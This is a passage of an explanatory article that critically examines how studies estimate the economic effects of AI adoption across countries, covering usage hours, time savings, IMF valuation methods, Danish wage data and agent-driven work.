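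Country statistics include the number of AI users for most of the world, but they cover the steps between usage and economic impact mainly for a few rich countries. Anyone who estimates a national economic effect directly from an adoption rate therefore has to make assumptions about most of those steps.

### Growth in users and growth in hours

ChatGPT's growth between April 2024 and April 2025 shows how much a user count can miss. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of users rose 42%, visits per user rose 50%, and the average visit lengthened from 7 minutes to 15. Together, these changes imply a 4.6-fold rise in total time spent. Time per user rose 3.2-fold, from about 38 minutes a month to two hours. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of the three factors add up, growth in the number of users accounts for less than a quarter of the increase in total time.

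| Country group | Users | Visits per user | Length of visit | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | +43% | +56% | +133% | 5.2 times |
| Upper-middle-income | +42% | +44% | +94% | 4.0 times |
| Lower-middle-income | +37% | +41% | +90% | 3.7 times |

The number of users grew almost equally fast in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, but total usage time grew about 30% more in the high-income group, which widened the gap in hours.

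The visit lengths are the weakest part of this calculation. Liu and colleagues note that the rise in mid-2024 doesn't match any major model release, and suggest that automated follow-up prompts may have kept people on the site. Some of the recorded time may also come from open tabs that nobody is reading. If the true average visit had lengthened only to 11 minutes, total time would have grown 3.3-fold. Longer visits also don't necessarily mean more finished work, since a user who needs five attempts to get a usable answer stays longer than one who needs two.

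OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures depth of use by counting reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer), which it calls "thinking capabilities". The "overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages.

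"Per person" here means per active subscriber to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month. OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually heavy users. Suppose 5% of adults in one country subscribe and use 100 units each, while 0.1% of adults in another subscribe and use 300 each. The second country would lead by three to one in OpenAI's comparison, but the first would have about 17 times as much use per adult. The gap between countries is also smaller than the gap within the plan, where a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much as the median user. Tokens measure how much work the model does, which is a poor guide to whether the answer was worth anything to an employer.

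### What the American lead could be worth

Bick and colleagues asked workers who had used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. With non-users counted as saving nothing, American workers saved 2.3% of their hours, compared with an average of 1.4% in the six European countries, which ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the United Kingdom. The researchers conclude that AI may have raised American labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than European productivity. American users saved only slightly more time each than European users, so most of the difference comes from the share of workers who use AI.

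Their other estimate, from a comparison of American industries, is several times larger. A worker adoption rate 10 points higher was associated with 3.7 points of extra productivity growth between late 2019 and late 2025, relative to the industry's earlier trend. From late 2022 onward, the extra growth was 2.9 points. Applied to the 11-point gap in adoption between American and European workers, these figures imply a cumulative American productivity advantage of 4.1 or 3.2 points.

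Bick and colleagues say that this estimate is not causal, and a simple check suggests it is much too high as a measure of AI's effect. If 10 more workers in every 100 adopt AI and total output rises 3.7%, each adopter must be producing about 37% more. But American users report saving only 6.1% of their hours. AI may also have benefits that don't show up as saved time, such as better work or new products, but these would have to be five times as large as the time savings to explain the difference.

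There is some evidence for a real link. Bick and colleagues found a similar relationship between AI adoption and productivity growth across industries in 29 European countries, and no such relationship for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI. But they measured European adoption in 2025 and productivity growth up to 2024, so industries that had grown quickly may have had more money to spend on AI. When they used the same method for employment, they did find a significant link for 2015 to 2019 in their main specification, so the method can pick up industry differences unrelated to generative AI.

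Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The range of 0.5 to 1.3 points is therefore the safer guide to the transatlantic gap, although it relies on workers' guesses and assumes that all the time saved becomes output.

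### Pricing saved time in 86 countries

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper from July, go much further and put a value on the time AI saves in 86 countries. They use five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, taken between January 2025 and February 2026, the last three of which include country data. Their "labour cost equivalent" is

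$$\text{LCE} = \sum_{c,t} C \, s_{c,t} \, h_t \, w_{c,t}$$

where *C* is the number of AI conversations in a year on all platforms, *s* is the share of them that come from country *c* and concern task *t*, *h* is the hours saved per conversation, and *w* is the country's hourly wage for the occupation that does the task.

Their example is the task "modify existing software", which makes up 4.3% of conversations, or about 34 million a week. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and an American wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved on this task is worth $293 billion a year.

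The total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the 86 countries' combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96% of it. The value equals 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones.

#### From Claude to all AI

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations people have with chatbots, so Fan and Nguyen estimate the number from assumptions. They start with an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users of Claude's website and assume that half are active on any day, with three conversations each. That makes about 200 million conversations a week. Assuming Claude has 25% of the market, they get 800 million a week for all AI.

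The estimate depends most on Claude's assumed market share. Claude receives only 3% to 4% of visits to chatbot websites, but Fan and Nguyen choose 25% because Claude is much stronger among businesses and programmers. With a 4% share, the same method would value the saved time at about $17 trillion, or a fifth of GDP, which is not believable. Their published range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion covers shares from 35% down to 15%. It appears to be based on a central estimate of $2.9 trillion, and using $2.7 trillion instead would give $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

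The estimate's growth is equally uncertain. It rose from $1.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion in six months, mostly because Fan and Nguyen scaled their estimate of total AI use in line with visits to Claude's website. If Claude was taking users from its competitors during those months, as seems likely, total use grew more slowly than visits to Claude's website did.

#### Hours saved, according to Claude

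The time savings are based on Claude's estimates of how long each task would take a person with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen tested the effect of statistical error in these estimates and found that the total stayed between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. That test can't detect a consistent bias. If Claude overstates the time people need for every kind of task, the total is too high.

The method also values nearly every classified conversation as paid work. A student's request for help with coursework counts as 2.5 hours of an education worker's time. If a third of conversations are about homework or private matters, much of the estimated value comes from time that nobody would have been paid for.

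Worker surveys suggest that the total of 4.2% of GDP is too high. Labour costs usually make up between half and two-thirds of GDP in rich countries, so that is roughly 6% to 8% of labour costs. American workers report saving 2.3% of their hours, and Europeans report saving less. AI users tend to earn more than average, which explains part of this roughly threefold gap, but probably not all of it.

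#### The concentration index

Fan and Nguyen's other measure, the AI concentration index, shows whether the saved time goes mainly to better-paid or worse-paid occupations. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean the savings tilt towards better-paid work. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. It fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

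Privacy rules may partly explain values near 1 in poor countries. Anthropic withholds a task's count in a country when the count is too small. Suppose a country has 400 conversations in the sample, 100 about one common software task and 300 spread evenly over 60 other tasks. If the threshold is 15, all 300 disappear from the data, and the country seems to use Claude only for software.

In 20 of the 81 countries with data in all three samples, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupational group. The index for those countries depends only on the size of that group and its place in the country's pay ranking, so it provides almost no information about how people there use AI.

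The formula also has a smaller problem. It multiplies each occupation's share of the savings by its share of employment, so the result isn't zero when savings are proportional to employment, although the paper says it should be. Applying the standard concentration index to the paper's US figures gives 0.44 instead of 0.49. The United States would probably still rank below India and Kenya after that correction, but small changes between samples are less reliable.

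### Adoption and national income

Richer countries use AI more, according to the AUI and most other measures. AI use can't have caused the income gaps between countries, which are decades older than ChatGPT. Higher income is more likely to be a cause of wider AI use, since computers and subscriptions cost money.

Other causes may raise both income and AI use. Bick and colleagues found that firms rewarding good performance have more AI users, and they cite earlier research linking American management practices to higher returns from computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Well-run firms may therefore be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI, even if AI has added little to their output yet.

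Fan and Nguyen's regressions support the same conclusion. On its own, income strongly predicts the value of saved time relative to GDP, but the link disappears when they control for a country's regulatory readiness for AI, the size of its service sector and other characteristics. They read this as evidence that policy matters, but warn that income and readiness may be too closely related to separate their effects. A high readiness score may also simply reflect a well-run state, in which case a new AI regulation would not bring the same benefit.

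Some of the correlation between AI adoption and GDP comes from how researchers build the measures. If 30% of Windows users in two countries use AI, but Microsoft's device factor is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other, their desktop rates are 27% and 9%. A correlation between these rates and GDP partly reflects higher computer ownership in rich countries. Construction also affects Fan and Nguyen's ratio, which includes wages in the value of saved time and divides by GDP. Wages and GDP rise together and largely cancel out, so the ratio mostly follows the number of Claude conversations per person.

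The World Bank's finding that income predicts the growth of ChatGPT use has a related weakness. Liu and colleagues measure growth as the number of visits or users added per resident. If visits per person rise from 2 to 4 in a rich country and from 0.2 to 0.4 in a poor one, both have doubled, but the rich country's measured growth is ten times larger. Income would therefore predict growth even if use grew by the same percentage in every country. They contrast the result with Google, whose growth was much less closely related to income, but they measured Google's growth as a ratio, so the contrast could come from the difference in formulas.

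### Pay, hours and jobs

A better test follows the same workers before and after they start using AI, and Denmark has the records to do this. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey about 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI could easily affect, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release.

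The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours up to June 2024, and its margin of error ruled out average effects above 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working time, but only 3% to 7% of that gain reached their pay. For someone earning 40,000 kroner a month, the time saved would be worth 1,120 kroner, of which 34 to 78 kroner would reach their pay.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the updated study, extends the records to December 2024. It again found no average effect, this time ruling out any above 2%, even among daily chatbot users. According to the summary by its publisher, RFBerlin, chatbot users earn more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. In a survey that asked about pay and AI use only once, this older difference would have looked like a benefit of AI.

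AI could still have raised output despite these results. About 85% of users put saved time into other tasks at work, which could raise output without changing pay or hours. The gains might then go to employers or customers. Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But they were too few to affect the average, and they might have been ambitious enough to move up anyway.

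The study also shows why measuring use directly matters. Many researchers compare occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Outcomes for young workers in exposed occupations have worsened in Denmark, as in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that this decline was no greater in workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which suggests that something else caused much of it.

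A rise in pay found using exposure data is equally easy to misread. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that average hourly earnings rose by about 2% in American occupations whose exposure had increased more. It attributes the rise to changes in who held the jobs and in the mix of full-time and part-time positions, rather than to higher pay for the same workers.

Employers report little change too. According to Fan and Nguyen's summary, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and most firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity.

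Findings of no effect on jobs can still leave room for large losses. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) starts from surveys in which American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working time using generative AI and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of it, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by 0.36 hours for each hour of use. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one comparison of occupations, they could not rule out a loss of up to 0.39, and in another up to 0.45. The comparisons are therefore consistent both with no job losses and with every saved hour becoming a lost hour of employment. The calculation assumes that workers' AI hours rise in proportion to their occupation's exposure, which nobody has confirmed.

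### Work done by agents

Agents undermine an early step in estimating economic impact from usage, because a person's hours of use no longer show how much work the AI did. A worker who gives an agent a task in the evening and checks the result in the morning may report ten minutes of AI use, although the agent did two days' work. Dividing the time saved by the time spent using AI would then give an absurdly high ratio.

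Surveys can also understate large time savings. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the highest answer is "More than 4 hours" a week, which the researchers count as five. Suppose four in every 100 workers have agents that save them 30 hours a week each. The survey would undercount their savings by 25 hours each, or 100 hours in total. If all 100 people work 40 hours a week, that is 2.5% of their working time, more than the entire saving American workers reported.

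Automated use probably already exceeds chat in Anthropic's traffic. Fan and Nguyen estimate from Anthropic's revenue that customers' programs made about 31 billion requests a year to its models through the API, roughly three times their figure for conversations on Claude.ai. They put the labour value of this traffic at $1.14 trillion a year, but leave it out of their $2.7 trillion estimate because they would have to guess where the work took place and what it was worth.

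The number of AI users can fall even as AI does more of the work. For example, a call centre might have 50 employees who each use a chatbot to draft replies. If the firm replaces the chatbot with an agent that answers customers directly, and keeps five employees to check it, the firm's AI users drop from 50 to five. If the other 45 find jobs that don't involve AI, the country's adoption rate falls, although AI now answers nearly all of the centre's customers.
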